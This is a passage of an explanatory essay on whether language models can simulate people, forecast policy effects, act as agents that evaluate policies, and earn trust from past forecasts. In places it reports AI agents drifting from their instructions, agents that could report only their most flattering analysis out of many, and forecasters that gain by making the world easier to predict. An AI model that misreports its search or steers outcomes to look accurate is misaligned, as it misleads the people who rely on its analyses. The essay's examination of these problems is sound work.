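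Li and Ji found much the same in real data. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either no intervention or one of 11 meant to strengthen concern about the climate, such as writing a letter to a future generation. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a measure of action, all on scales from 0 to 100. Three small, cheap models simulated every participant: Claude 3 Haiku (2024), GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025).

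| | Average error in a person's answers (points) | Average error in treatment effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' answers were almost as realistic as those from regressions, which are standard statistical formulas that predict an answer from a person's characteristics, but their errors in predicting effects were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the predicted effects had a correlation of only 0.10. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o mini gave the most realistic answers, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten where it predicted effects most accurately.

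Choosing prompts for realism could make the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji looked for better prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as someone without a finished trial would have to. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the real answers of six similar people, but this prompt made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which took the model through a psychological theory of how values lead to action, improved the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing prompts for realism wouldn't reliably have selected it. Even with this prompt, the average error was between 5.4 and 5.8 points, higher than that of the regressions.

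The comparison slightly favours regressions over language models, because a regression has to be fitted to real people's answers, and a council that hasn't run a trial has none. The factor of 2.1 is therefore a good reason not to use simulated people where data from real ones exist. It doesn't show whether a simulation would be more accurate than a councillor's guess, because nobody tested councillors.

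### What people say and what they do

The models in Li and Ji's study made their largest errors in predicting action, which the experimenters measured by letting participants work to have up to eight trees planted. On average, the models' predictions were off by about 15 to 18 points for individual answers about belief and policy, and by more than 40 points for tree planting.

Real people's belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with working for the trees (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 among the people GPT-4o mini simulated, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt based on psychological theory. The model seems to have inferred people's actions partly from their beliefs, which is reasonable in general but doesn't describe these participants very well.

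Li and Ji then rewrote some of the interventions to remove their persuasive force or to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on belief and policy support mostly moved in the expected direction, but the predicted effects on tree planting rose and fell with no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes improved the prediction for one intervention, left it about the same for a second and made it much worse for a third.

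This is a problem for simulations of home visits. A simulated mother who welcomes the visitor is likely to report that her son will now go to school, even though a real mother may be just as grateful for the visit and still be unable to make her 15-year-old go.

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested models on COVID-19 vaccination, which mattered more to people than planting trees. They used two trials of ways to encourage vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana, where official records showed who had been vaccinated. They tested GPT-4o and four open models from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, and set aside 60% of each trial to check the predictions. In that part of the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points.

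After training on other vaccination experiments and surveys, the four open models put the effect of the payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, predicted 4.2, which looks like a success. But 4.2 is also the figure that the original researchers had published for the whole trial, before GPT-4o existed. The model may simply have read it. (Reading isn't enough by itself, as the Swedish trial is also in OLMo 2's training data, and OLMo 2 did not reproduce its results.)

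The researchers also trained the open models on a pilot consisting of a fifth of the trial. Before this, the models' predicted vaccination rates were sometimes off by as much as 75 points; afterward, they closely matched the actual rates. In Sweden the models could also predict to some degree who would get vaccinated, though a regression on four questions about vaccines did this about equally well. But their predictions of the payment's effect reflected the pilot's chance error. The payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points in the Swedish pilot, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted an increase of between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

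Across the five Swedish treatments, the typical error of these models was 2.3 to 3.0 points. Predicting no effect for every treatment would have given a typical error of 2.3. Chance variation among the participants could by itself produce errors of up to 3.5 points, so even a trial with thousands of participants was too small to distinguish a model that understood the interventions from one that didn't.

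Batistoni and colleagues also explain how a model can predict individuals well but miss the effect of a policy. If a treatment changes the vaccination rate by 5 percentage points, accounting for that effect improves the Brier score by only about 0.002. Nearly all of the score depends on knowing what sort of person would get vaccinated without the treatment.

The same problem limits *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of pensions in China. Workers there who are outside formal employment can choose whether to join a public pension scheme, and which of two to join. The team trained Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, to predict these choices, using explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. On 2,350 workers from a 2019 survey, the trained model scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about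 level with the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. It averaged 0.75 on four other surveys.

Those are good scores for predicting who has a pension. But the authors propose using the model to estimate what would happen if a province changed its subsidies or minimum contributions, and they didn't test it against the measured effect of any such change. The data on each worker included whether they had been enrolled before and for how many years. Like last year's absence figures, that history can make forecasts accurate without showing what a new policy would change.

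### Asking the newest models directly

Most of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and the ones Li and Ji chose were among the cheapest available even when new. Their failures don't show what current models can do. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It also asks the model to predict the effect directly instead of simulating people.

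Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, collected plans that researchers had filed for 36 economics papers, nearly all of them randomised trials. She gave the plans to six models without web access and asked them how large each effect would be. The results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The exception was the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for which this was true only of the 21 papers from May onwards, with 862 effects.

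She measured errors in standard deviations so that she could average them across trials that measured different outcomes. If pupils' absence rates in the council's city have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, GPT-6 Astra's average error of 0.098 standard deviations would be about 1 percentage point, and its median error of 0.053 would be about half a point.

These errors are small partly because the effects are small. Predicting the average effect from the other papers every time, without reading the plan at all, gives an average error of 0.122, or 1.2 points of absence. The models' advantage is clearer in the squared error, which gives more weight to big misses:

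| Forecaster | Average squared error, papers since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| No effect | 0.0400 |

The models can clearly predict some of what these interventions do. GPT-6 Astra's squared error is 39% lower than the simple average's. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could have predicted. Where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the reduction is 55%.

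They also don't exaggerate effects the way GPT-4's simulated respondents did. For the three newest models, a line through the forecasts and results had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect calibration. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five models' ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1's were too narrow and contained it 65% of the time. The ranges tended to be wider where the forecasts were worse, so their width gave some indication of which effects were hard to predict.

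More capable models generally did better in Vivalt's test, but in the simulations of the 15 studies, the frontier models distorted effects more than a small model did. The two tests used different experiments and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the simulation method is plausibly at fault. A model forecasting as an analyst can take into account that most attendance schemes achieve little, but a model playing 2,000 parents one at a time can't use that knowledge, because no parent would know what happened to the others.

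Vivalt's results may overstate how well the models would forecast for a council. She drew 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, but only 1,459 passed all her checks. Most of the others failed because they had no clear match in the published results. She also favoured detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Such plans often state how large an effect the trial could detect, which gives a forecaster a hint about what the researchers expected. Her test included no human forecasters, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would beat an economist who knows about school attendance.

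Still, an error as large as the one in the truancy example would be unusual for these models. Predicting 4 points when the true effect is 1.5 is a miss of 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's average. It would not be extraordinary, because a few papers with very large misses account for much of the total error. The council would do well to describe its scheme as fully as a researcher would, including who makes the visits and how often, and to ask for a range as well as a single figure. The visits break even at 2 points, so a range of 3 to 5 would be a fair case for paying for them, while a range of 1 to 7 would be a good reason to hold the lottery first.

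## Can AI agents discover social causes from data?

Most policies are never tested by lottery. A council may have started home visits in some districts years ago without planning how to evaluate them, so somebody has to work out what the visits did from the council's records alone. Economists do a lot of this work, but slowly, and they never study most policies. Several groups have therefore given the job to AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task, write and run code, and correct their own mistakes. Unlike simulated respondents, these agents work with data about real people.

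### What the records leave out

The main obstacle is confounding, where something affects both who gets a policy and the outcome, as prosperity did in the comparison of cities with and without home visits.

A common way round this is a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose home visits began in the north of a city, where absence then fell from 12% to 9%. The south kept its fines, and absence there fell from 11% to 10%. Looking only at the north would suggest an effect of 3 points, but some of that fall might have happened anyway. The method uses the south to estimate how much:

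(9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points.

The method compares changes, not levels, so it doesn't matter that the north started with more absence. The estimate is right if absence in the north would also have fallen by 1 point without the visits. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and nobody observed what would have happened in the north without the visits.

| Northern absence this year if there had been no visits | True effect of the visits (points) |
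|---|---|
| 11%, because it would have fallen as it did in the south | −2 |
| 9%, because a new bus route opened in the same autumn | 0 |
| 13%, because a large employer had just closed | −4 |

All three rows fit the four recorded figures equally well. Records on a million more pupils would make those figures more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. Analysts usually check whether the two areas moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this check can't detect the effect of a bus route that opened at the same time as the visits began. Unless somebody knows about the route or thinks to ask, an agent can do the subtraction correctly and still be wrong by the full size of the effect.

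### Agents that write policy evaluations

The largest experiment of this kind is Autonomous Policy Evaluation, or APE, which David Yanagizawa-Drott runs at the University of Zurich. The Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* is built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent proposes a question about a policy, downloads public data, writes and runs the statistical code, and drafts a full academic paper. If it can't get the data, it is instructed to change the question and never to invent numbers. Eleven other models from seven companies rank the ideas, act as referees and check the code. The automation wasn't quite complete at the start. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes a set-up form in which a person chose the policy area, the method and other settings.

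Each finished paper enters a tournament whose entrants include other AI papers and about 40 recent articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers without being told who wrote them and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever paper comes first. A rating system that Microsoft designed for ranking players then estimates each paper's quality, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The ranking uses μ − 3σ, so a paper with an estimated quality of 25 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 16 until more matches reduce the uncertainty.

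In February 2026, the AI papers won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. By the spring, they were winning about 17%, based on the 82.9% that *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports for the human papers. The lab had also switched to a different Gemini model as judge in the meantime, which may account for some of the apparent progress.

A language model can apply a referee's standards to a paper's text, but it can't check the paper's findings against what the policy really did. APE instructs its judge to reward new questions, credible designs and frankness about weaknesses, and to mark down papers whose own checks fail. The judge would probably still rank a well-argued paper with a bug in its code above a clumsy one with the right answer, because the bug isn't visible in the text. APE reruns the code separately and penalises papers that fail, but many errors get through. Cowen (2026),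 in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an *Economist* report that Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers. The verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, in some cases bad enough to invalidate the main result.

Published economics papers also contain serious errors. *The Economist* had a verification company check 100 papers that the top five journals accepted in 2026, and one in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different procedures, so the 84% and 10% figures are not precisely comparable, but procedure alone can't explain so wide a gap. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles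 or their appendices, though a discrepancy can be trivial. Still, agents may be more useful for now at checking human evaluations than at producing their own.

The Zurich lab warns that its papers "should not be used for evidence-based policy making" (quoted in the catalogue entry *Project APE*, 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attaches a similar warning to the five papers in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026). His system turns a one-line topic into a complete study, and time-stamps its plan of analysis before it has any results. One paper dates the first data centre in each of 182 American counties and finds no detectable change in household electricity prices over the next six years. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, calls AI tools "shockingly good" at much of what economists produce, and may well be right. But Furman says that nobody has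 verified his five papers, and a council would need someone to verify a paper before acting on it.

### Better where others have already been

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, asked whether APE's agents do better on well-studied subjects. Zampa used a language model to turn each of 1.67 million economics abstracts into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects got similar numbers. An APE paper had high "literature support" if its numbers were very close to those of the 100 most similar abstracts. A paper on the minimum wage would presumably have more literature support than one on home visits for truants.

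Among the AI papers, one standard deviation more literature support was associated with an Elo rating 45 points higher. That is a modest advantage, equivalent to a 56% chance of winning a match instead of 50%. Among the 41 human papers, the difference was 11 points, which Zampa couldn't distinguish from zero.

Agents may write better papers when they have many examples to follow, or the judge, also a language model, may favour papers on familiar subjects. Zampa leans towards the first explanation, because a judge that favoured familiar subjects should have done so for human papers too. However, there were only 41 familiar human papers, and the margin of error runs from −34 to 56 points, so they could have had an advantage as large as the AI papers did. If Zampa is right, agents are least reliable on policies that nobody has evaluated, which are the ones a council would most like to use them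 for.

### The same data and different answers

A council that commissions one AI evaluation might also wonder what a second would have found. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six questions, and kept them from seeing one another's work. Economists use "nonstandard errors" for differences in results that come from analysts' choices, which the ordinary standard error leaves out because it covers only chance variation in the sample.

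One question was whether daily trading in a large American fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. The 90 agents that measured trading in dollars found that it grew by about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it shrank by almost 5% a year. Both answers were correct because the fund's price had roughly doubled, but someone who read only one report would not have learned that the answer depended on the measure. Another question, about one kind of trading cost, specified the measure, and all 150 agents found a fall, which most put between 6.2% and 6.6% a year.

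The choices also depended on the model. Of the 100 agents running Sonnet 4.6, 87 measured the market's efficiency with one standard statistic, while all 50 agents running Opus 4.6 used another. A council that switched models could therefore get a different answer even if its schools had not changed.

Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of reducing the disagreement among the agents. They first gave the agents written criticism from other AI agents. Many revised their work, but the changes went in different directions and left the results as far apart as before. Next, they showed each agent the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest. The spread of results then fell sharply on several questions, including by 98% for the trading cost and by 80% for the effect of trades on prices.

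The agents' convergence on the other questions is weak evidence that they had found the truth, since the trading question suggests they would have copied a bad example as readily. The five model reports on that question disagreed, with two using dollars, two using shares and one counting trades. If the agents had been weighing the arguments, most would have had no reason to change their measure, but 136 of the 150 did. Of the 90 that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The overall spread did not change. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding.

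Human analysts disagree too. In the earlier study that Gao and Xiao took as their model, 164 teams of researchers analysed one set of market data, and their choices added about as much uncertainty as the luck of the sample did. The people used a wider range of methods than the agents, all 150 of which fitted a straight line through time. The agents' questions were also about trends and not causes. An evaluation of home visits would add further choices, such as which districts to compare and whether parallel trends means falling by the same number of points or by the same percentage. (With the figures above, the percentage version gives an effect of −1.9 in place of −2.)

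One big advantage of agents is that they are cheap. The typical first analysis cost about $3 and took under an hour. A council could commission 100 analyses, which would hardly be practical with economists, and look at the spread of results to see which analytical choices the answer depends on.

### Keeping a log of the search

Because AI agents can easily run many analyses, they can find effects that are only due to chance. If the visits did nothing and an agent runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of finding an "effect" by luck, the chance that at least one finds an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent reports only that one, the council will see a significant result without knowing about the other 19 analyses.

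Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, proposes a partial remedy. The researcher writes down the task and fixes the data and the scoring program, and the agent can edit only one file of code. A log records every version with its score, including the failures. After the search, the researcher tests the winning version once on data the agent never had.

Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tried this by having the agent combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. The agent made 661 attempts across three separate searches. The table gives the error of each search's winner as a multiple of the simple average's error.

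| | On the data used in the search | On the held-back data |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Search 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Search 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three looked like improvements at first, but the third turned out to be worse than the average. The other two held up, although with only 36 quarters of new data, neither lead is statistically significant. The model might also have drawn on information about those years from its training. The logs show that the agents drifted from their instructions. The agents were told to tune one method without combining it with others, but all three searches added something else.

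Held-back data are much less help with a causal question. Shin could score a growth forecast because growth figures arrive every quarter. The council could hold back a year of attendance records, but no year's records contain how much school northern pupils would have missed without the visits, so the council couldn't use them to score the estimated effect. The log would still be useful, because a councillor who saw that the agent had tried 40 comparison districts and reported the most flattering one would have reason to be suspicious even without held-back data.

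### Choosing a method and moving a finding

The hardest part may be choosing a study design that suits the policy. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this using 744 published policy studies. A model reads about a policy and its setting, then proposes a method, the groups to compare, what to measure and the assumptions needed for the answer to hold. A grading program compares the proposal with what the original researchers did. On 74 studies from 2025, the best single model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1. A team of agents built on the same model, with separate roles for theory, method and criticism, scored 0.665.

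GPT-5.1 scored 49.3% on the choice of method, lower than the 57% it would have scored by always answering difference-in-differences, which 42 of the 74 studies used. The benchmark may be too strict, though, because there is often more than one sound way to study a policy and the grader compares answers only with the published design. GPT-5.1 also dates from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

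Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) set a less demanding task in *EconCausal*. They collected 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals and tested whether 19 models could identify each effect as positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant. The best models were right about 84% of the time. Models did far worse in 124 cases that described a study from one setting and asked about a comparable effect in another, where the result had been different. Their average accuracy was 44%, compared with 56% when the misleading study was left out. A council officer who pastes in a glowing report from another city and asks whether visits would work here may be making the answer less accurate in the same way.

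Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, getting 81% of these cases right. People also find them hard. On a small sample, three economists scored 47%, compared with 36% for the commercial models.

The models also recognised only 19% of the effects that the original studies had reported as not significant. Many programmes do very little, so this could be a serious fault in an adviser. The low score is partly an artefact of the question, however, because whether a small effect counts as significant depends on how many people were in the study. A model that estimates the size of an effect, as in Vivalt's test, can give a number near zero without having to guess whether the study found it significant.

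### Measuring a political lean

If a model says that raising the minimum wage doesn't cost jobs, it may be biased or it may be right. A questionnaire about its opinions can't separate the two. When researchers already know the sign of an effect, they can look at the model's mistakes instead. In a follow-up, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, proceeded roughly as follows:

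1. They had four language models say, for each finding, what a supporter of government intervention would expect and what a supporter of free markets would expect. The models didn't see the result, and two economists checked a sample of the labels.
2. They kept the 1,056 findings on which the two camps would disagree. In 878 of these, one of the camps turned out to be right.
3. They asked 20 models for the sign and compared their accuracy when the interventionists were right with their accuracy when the free-marketeers were.

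Commercial models got 61% of politically contested questions right, compared with 75% of other questions. Across all 20 models, accuracy was 70.3% when the evidence favoured intervention and 59.8% when it favoured markets. Seventeen models did better when the evidence favoured intervention. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, are all fairly recent and had small gaps in the opposite direction. The gap was widest in health care, at 20 percentage points, and was only 1 point in trade.

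This gap doesn't prove a political lean, because the interventionists were right in 58% of the 878 cases. If a model with no political lean knew 40% of the answers and guessed the interventionist side 58% of the time on the rest, it would be right in about 75% of the cases that favour intervention and 65% of those that favour markets. That gap of about 10 points is nearly as large as the real one.

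Lee and colleagues also report a better measure, which counts the direction of the errors:

lean = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards markets) ÷ all errors.

The guessing model would score zero, because its errors in the two directions cancel out. The commercial models averaged +2.3 and the open ones +7.3. For a typical commercial model, which made about 270 errors, a score of +2.3 means about six more errors towards intervention than towards markets. The models probably do lean towards intervention, but the commercial ones lean much less than the accuracy gap suggests.

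Both measures treat the findings of published studies as correct, so they are only as reliable as those findings. Many of the studies rest on assumptions like parallel trends, and journals may prefer some results to others. Randomised trials would be a more reliable standard where enough of them exist. A council that suspects its model is biased towards support over penalties for truancy could collect trials in which support worked better and trials in which it didn't, ask the model to predict each result, and count its errors in each direction. It would need many trials, because an imbalance of six errors in 270 would not show up in a set of 20.

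## Does a good record carry over to decisions that cannot be tested?

The council can hold its lottery and count the missed days, but a parliament that wants to replace its pension system can't run a test like that. The country will have only one pension system, and many of the people affected won't retire for thirty years. Each war or new constitution also happens only once. People who want to rely on an AI adviser for decisions like these usually point to its track record, meaning its past claims, each checked against what happened. They argue that because the model was right about claims people could check, it makes sense to trust it on claims they can't.

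People often trust each other with untested decisions because of a good record, and often sensibly. A patient trusts a surgeon with a rare operation partly because the common ones went well. But this reasoning holds only if whatever made the adviser reliable in the checked cases also applies in the unchecked one. A surgeon's steady hands and knowledge of anatomy carry over to the rare operation. If a model forecasts well mainly because it processes more news than any human could, that skill will be little help with a pension system that nobody has tried yet.

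*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what a developer claims, what has been tested, and whether the two match. The paper applies this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but does little to support some developers' broader claim that it shows general graduate-level reasoning. Likewise, matching professional forecasters in a tournament is good evidence of how well a system answers tournament questions, but relying on it for pension reform requires separate evidence.

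### Answers that leaked into the test

The quickest way to build a long track record for a model is a backtest, in which researchers have it forecast as if it were, say, January 2022, then score the forecasts against what happened next. This takes hours instead of years, but the model's training data may already include those outcomes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that answers can leak into tests that use past questions. Sometimes a model can infer the answer from the fact that it is already known. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researcher can already mark the answer, it must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.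 Search engines can also reveal later information, even when the results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which most of the world first heard of during the pandemic.

Telling a language model to ignore knowledge from after the chosen day doesn't solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify that knowledge.

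Even a little leaked information about outcomes can greatly improve a model's backtest score. Suppose an honest forecast would have given 40% to something that then happened, for a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, where lower is better. A model that has picked up a few hints might move halfway to the truth and say 70%, which scores 0.09. Moving halfway gives it three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the outcome. In general, a model that moves a fraction w of the way to the truth has its honest score multiplied by (1 − w)². *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), the source of this calculation, concludes that leakage helps most on events that surprised people at the time and then received a lot of coverage. The financial crisis of 2008 and COVID-19 fit that description, so asking whether an AI adviser "would have seen them coming" is close to the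 worst possible backtest.

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came at least 30 days after the end of the training data, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern auditors take for leakage, because the models' information was more out of date for the later questions. The largest false signal was 0.061 Brier points, about three times the gap between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

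Auditors can check for leakage more reliably with a reference from outside the backtest. Accuracy based on real knowledge should decline gradually, so a sudden drop exactly where the training data end suggests memorised answers. Auditors can also use difference-in-differences, comparing the model with a second one whose training data end before any of the questions begin. Zhang and Stadie used such methods on five models that the ordinary check would have flagged, and found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested. A backtest can therefore count as evidence if someone has run such checks.

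### From the tested cases to the untested one

A model may have earned its good record on questions unlike the ones a government has to decide. Paleka and colleagues report that more than half of the 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench were about security and defence, and that nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts. Organisers of forecasting contests also need questions whose answers will be clear and will arrive soon, and few of the difficult questions before a parliament meet either requirement.

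The number of questions can make a record look longer than it is when many of the answers depend on the same event. For example, if a hundred questions were asked in September 2024 about American politics and the economy in 2025, many of the answers would depend on who won the presidential election. A forecaster that treated one candidate's victory as certain would do either very well or very badly on all of those questions together, while one that gave honest probabilities would score in between. If many models entered, the one with the best score might well be one that had treated the right candidate's victory as certain, and much of its record would then come from a single lucky guess.

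Accuracy may also depend on how surprising the truth is. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 40 published policy evaluations, some with results most people would expect and some with the opposite. Having the models reason step by step multiplied the odds of a right answer by 17 on the obvious cases, but by only about 5 on the counter-intuitive ones. If a model would otherwise be right half the time, step-by-step reasoning would raise its accuracy to about 95% on the obvious cases and 83% on the counter-intuitive ones. Forty cases is a small sample, and 83% would still be useful. But a government most needs good advice when the common expectation is wrong, and a record built mainly on obvious cases will overstate a model's accuracy in those situations.

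Scale can change the effect of a policy even when it serves the same kind of people. For a trial with 1,000 families, the council can pick its dozen best outreach workers. If it extends the visits to the whole city, it has to hire a hundred more, and some will be bad at the job. A model could predict the trial's result exactly and still be wrong about the full programme.

The main difficulty with pensions is time. A parliament that votes in 2027 to raise the pension age may want to know how many people over 80 will be poor in 2065. No language model has a record of forecasting anywhere near that far ahead, because OpenAI released GPT-3, the first one that many people used, in 2020. By 2065 the model that made the forecast will be obsolete, so the result will come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust it.

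People may never agree on whether a constitution has succeeded. Suppose a new one makes amendments very difficult and is still in force fifty years later. Its defenders will point to the stability it brought, while its critics will object that large majorities couldn't change a rule they hated. Even if a model had correctly predicted every event of those fifty years, that would not settle whether its advice to adopt the constitution was right.

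### When people adapt to the policy

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models based on how people behaved under an old policy can fail to predict the effects of a new one, because people choose what to do partly in response to policy. Economists now call this the Lucas critique. Lucas also claimed that the features that make an economic model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for judging policies. If he was right, a good forecasting record is not evidence that an adviser can judge policies well.

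The classic example is unemployment and inflation. For a time, countries with higher inflation appeared in the data to have lower unemployment, and a government could conclude that accepting higher inflation would create more jobs. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, so the extra jobs disappear even though inflation remains high.

Something similar could happen with truancy. Suppose pupils miss 12% of school days, 4% with a doctor's note and 8% without, and the council fines parents only for absence without a note. A model trained on the city's records might correctly predict that doubling the fine will cut absence without a note from 8% to 6%. But parents might also respond to the higher fine by getting more notes, so that absence with a note rises from 4% to 5.5%. Total absence would then fall by half a percentage point, not two.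 The higher fine would have made a note a less reliable sign of illness than it was in the old records.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites a partial reply from economists, who argue that the public will take a long time to notice a small enough change in policy, so past patterns should hold in the meantime. This may apply when a central bank raises interest rates by slightly more than usual, but it can't apply to a new pension system, because the government will announce it widely.

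The critique applies to any person or model that extrapolates from old data. It would not apply to a head teacher or a model that worked out that parents would go to their doctors. But tournaments seldom require this kind of reasoning, so a good record is little evidence of whether a model can do it.

### When people react to the forecast

People can react to an adviser's predictions as well as to the policy itself. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is a performative prediction, a term from *Performative Prediction* (2020).

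Suppose a government agency publishes a forecast of how many people will leave a struggling town of 100,000 next year. Shop owners, employers and house buyers all read it. If the agency forecast that nobody would leave, 5% would go anyway. Each percentage point in the forecast drives out a further 0.6% of residents. With p as the forecast share,

share who leave = 0.05 + 0.6p.

The forecast is accurate only if the share who leave equals p. Setting p = 0.05 + 0.6p gives 0.4p = 0.05, so p = 0.125, or 12.5%.

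| Published forecast | Share who leave | Error (points) | Residents who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 8% | 3 | 8,000 |
| 8% | 9.8% | 1.8 | 9,800 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 12,500 |
| 20% | 17% | 3 | 17,000 |

The only accurate forecast causes the town to lose 7,500 more residents than a forecast of zero would have, yet anyone who judged the agency by its accuracy would give it a perfect score.

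The agency doesn't have to intend any of this. Suppose it forecasts from its old data that 5% of residents will leave, and 8% do. It then forecasts 8% for the next year, and 9.8% leave. If it keeps updating its forecast this way and residents react in the same way every year, its error shrinks from 3 points to 1.8 to about 1.1, and the agency can report steady improvement while departures rise towards 12.5% a year. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general pattern as a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and its release then changes the data.

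Choosing a different scoring rule can change which forecast scores best. If the agency must state each resident's probability of leaving and each forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better, the average score is 0.05 for a forecast of 0% and 0.109 for 12.5%. The false forecast of 0% now scores better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty, the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate in some situations, because the forecaster gains by making the world easier to predict.

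Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide from the forecast whether to take their money out, and given how they react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the scores can't distinguish an AI that calms depositors from one that probably brings down the bank.

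Some earlier economists feared that an accurate public forecast might not exist, since people could always react in a way that proved it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that one exists under fairly mild conditions. The outcome has to stay within fixed limits and respond to the forecast continuously, without jumps. For example, a share of residents can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the true share is at or above a forecast of 0% and at or below a forecast of 100%. If the true share changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

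Knowing that such a forecast exists doesn't tell anyone what it is. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. The accurate forecast therefore depends on the adviser's reputation. If the residents had trusted the agency half as much, so that each point drove out 0.3% of them, the accurate forecast would have been about 7.1%.

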